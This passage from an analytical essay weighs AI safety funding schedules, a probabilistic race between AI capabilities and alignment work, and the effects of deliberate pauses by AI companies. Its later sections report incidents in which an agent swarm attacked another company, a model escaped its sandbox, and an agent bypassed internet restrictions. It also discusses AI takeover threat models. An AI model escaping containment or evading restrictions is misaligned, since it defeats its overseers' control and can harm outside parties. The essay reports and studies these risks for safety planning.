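Funders were then spending at most 3%. Moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2040 cuts the recommended spending rate by more than half if success is of medium difficulty, and by more than three-quarters if it is hard.

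Greater difficulty calls for faster spending on the shortest timeline and slower spending on the other two, probably because of the S-shaped curve. At the flat bottom of the curve, a little more work hardly changes the chance of success. A funder with decades to spare should therefore save until she can pay for enough work to reach the steep part, but one who expects AGI in 2030 doesn't have time to save.

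The choice of spending schedule matters much less when AGI is expected late and success is hard. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the model's measure of success by 39% with a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a median of 2050 and hard difficulty.

The recommended rates depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. A month later he drew nearly all the inputs at random to find a policy that would work in many worlds, and the best constant rate was then only 4–6% a year. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is likely to arrive early. The evidence for spending more than 3% a year is therefore better than the evidence for spending 35%.

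In a variant of Cook and Corlouer's model, funders draw down a stock of people, skills and trust. The best plan in this variant is to make the greatest effort after the most likely arrival date, because the stock is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling. A commenter on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought this result was so counterintuitive that it might count against the model.

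Funders who save their money also risk losing it suddenly, which a smooth rate of return does not reflect. More than half of the likely funders' wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of their publication.

### A race between two amounts of work

Cook and Corlouer assume that safety research and AI capabilities do not affect each other. A simpler example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that advanced AI and alignment each need between 1 and 10,000 units of work, and that the two difficulties are independent and log-uniform over that range. If people put equal effort into each, alignment is ready first half the time.

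Now make AI ten times harder to build, so that it needs between 10 and 100,000 units. It can arrive before alignment is ready only if both difficulties lie between 10 and 10,000. Each has a three-quarters chance of lying there, and if both do, either is equally likely to be lower. The chance that AI comes first is therefore

3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 28%

and the chance that alignment is ready in time rises from 50% to 72%. If alignment is also ten times harder, the chance goes back to 50%.

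The next table shows the chance that alignment is ready before advanced AI, once AI has become ten times harder to build. The last column assumes that people put 100 times as much effort into capabilities as into alignment. Under that assumption, the chance was 12.5% before the increase in difficulty.

| Change in alignment's difficulty | Equal effort | 100 times more effort on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
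| None | 72% | 28% |
| About 3 times harder | 62% | 20% |
| 10 times harder | 50% | 12.5% |
| About 32 times harder | 38% | 7% |

The value of learning that AI is hard to build depends on what this implies about the difficulty of alignment. If the logarithms of the two difficulties have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, a forecaster who learns that AI is ten times harder should expect alignment to be about three times harder, which leaves more than half the apparent benefit. If the correlation is 1, the forecaster should expect alignment to be ten times harder too, and no benefit remains.

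This calculation doesn't include dates. If investors lost interest and effort on both capabilities and alignment halved, AI would arrive later, but alignment work would be no more likely to be finished by then. Slow growth in inputs helps only if it slows alignment work less than capabilities work.

Past failure to build AI is also less reassuring if alignment remains unsolved. Suppose people have put 100 units of effort into each problem without solving either. Both difficulties must then lie between 100 and 10,000, and the chance of alignment coming first is still 50%. A forecaster who considered only the failure to build AI would raise that chance to 75%.

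Advanced AI that arrives before alignment work is finished would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. If it does so half the time, the rise from 50% to 72% in the chance that alignment is finished first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 14%.

### Whether the two difficulties go together

Safety research can go out of date if AI turns out to need new methods, which is one reason to expect a positive correlation. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Losing the rest is like making alignment 3 to 100 times harder, at least for work finished before the methods changed.

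Alignment research may also have to wait for more capable models, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, slow progress in capabilities also delays the alignment work that depends on it.

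A third link is the difficulty of judging whether an AI has done messy work well. This is partly why developers find it hard to train AI on such work, and it also makes subtle misalignment hard for them to notice.

Some researchers, by contrast, think that the safest approaches to alignment require answers to hard philosophical questions. Answering them could take a century, regardless of how quickly anyone builds AI or how many chips it needs. Cook and Corlouer defend their assumption of independence differently. They acknowledge that AI assistants may speed up safety research, and that spending on safety may draw attention to AI and bring more investment in capabilities, but they expected the overall effect on their results to be small.

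The correlation therefore depends on why AI is hard. If the same methods only need more computation, most safety research keeps its value and the forecaster can use a figure close to 72%. If AI needs a new paradigm, as LeCun believes, 50% or less is more reasonable. A forecaster who is unsure which explanation is right should expect a harder AI problem to help somewhat, but clearly less than independence implies.

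### How delay can lower or raise the risk

Delay increases the total amount of work done, and it also gives more time for serial research, in which each result depends on the one before it. Cook and Corlouer describe a field held back by a few key problems that only a few people can solve. Ten times as many researchers would not finish ten years of that work in one year, so extra years would help more than extra staff.

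Cotton-Barratt argues from the size of the field, which he expects to grow as people pay more attention to AI. Some preparation also takes a long time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which is worth more if advanced AI arrives later, whereas detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth more if it arrives soon.

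People may also use the time to learn from accidents. OpenAI lost control of a swarm of agents, which attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei treats this as a warning and argues that a more capable swarm with similar goals could have done catastrophic damage. In Cook and Corlouer's model, six months' warning improves the measure of success by 36% if funders can spend a tenth of their money in that time, and a year's warning improves it by 56% if they can spend a fifth.

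But accidents are useful warnings only if people have enough time to respond before AI can take over. If AI is harder to build at every level, the accidents also come later, and people may have no more time to react. They gain time if the added difficulty lengthens the gap between AI that can cause an alarming incident and AI that can take over.

Other effects of delay raise the risk:

- Developers may accumulate surplus chips, which is why Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast.
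- More organisations may become able to build AGI. Cook and Corlouer think influence over its development will eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015, partly because there will be more developers to influence and more groups trying to do so.
- People who warned of early AI may lose credibility. Cotton-Barratt feared that this would make it harder to get attention for later arrival, although he thought careful communication could prevent it.

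Surplus hardware can cancel all of a delay's benefit while cancelling only part of the delay. Suppose a slowdown sets AI progress back a year, and stockpiled chips later let developers make up six months of that. AI arrives six months later than it would have, but alignment researchers have gained a year at the start and lost six months near the end. If time near the end is twice as useful to them as time at the start, they are no better off.

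Amodei's argument that researchers need capable systems to study also favours a delay near the end of development over one in 2023. Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar recommendation by asking what timing would be best for people already alive, who will die without the medical progress that superintelligence might bring. Under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Because he judges delay by its effect on people alive today, the best timing in his models often carries a high risk of catastrophe, which someone more concerned with future generations would not accept. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

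### Delay that people choose

AI companies began slowing their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this to further security failures, including an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

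A deliberate pause affects alignment research differently from a delay caused by the difficulty of building advanced AI. During a pause, capabilities work stops while researchers keep studying existing models. The next system will probably resemble those models, so little of this research goes out of date. In the race example, a pause adds only to the effort on alignment, so it improves the odds that alignment is finished first even if the difficulty of building advanced AI and the difficulty of aligning it are perfectly correlated.

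However, a pause slows only the developers who take part, unlike a hard problem, which slows them all. If the leading company stops for a year and its closest rival is three months behind, the rival can catch up in three months. In Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety staff, says many researchers inside the companies feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

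Amodei therefore wants companies and governments to slow down together. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't pull ahead during the slowdown (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose the benefits of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

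In September he wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. Under the log-uniform model, the effect would be small unless those years were unusually productive. Cook and Corlouer guessed that spending on safety research had grown by 25% a year. If the total work done grows at that rate, two more years would multiply it by 1.56. That would add only five percentage points to the chance of success if the possible difficulty spans four orders of magnitude. To add 25 points, researchers would have to do nine times as much useful work in those two years as in all the years before.

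That isn't absurd if Amodei is right that earlier models taught researchers very little and current ones are a "gold mine of insight". AI that can do research might also multiply what safety teams achieve, though it would do the same for capabilities teams once the pause ended. The five-point figure also rests on the assumption that nobody knows the difficulty to within a factor of 10,000. Someone who thinks alignment is a large but well-understood engineering job should expect two years to help much more.

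Companies have promised far shorter waits. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

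Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is the lower part of Amodei's range.

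Even those totals are too high, because a company can keep using its previous model during each wait. If every new model makes research 30% faster than the last, a 14-day wait delays progress by about three days, and six of them delay it by less than three weeks. Six 90-day waits would delay it by about four months.

The value of such short delays depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Anthropic used its postponement to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such work can improve in a few weeks and may prevent a misaligned model from escaping. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful operation will be enough for much more powerful ones. If aligning those systems requires a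 scientific discovery that nobody has made, six weeks will rarely be enough to make it.
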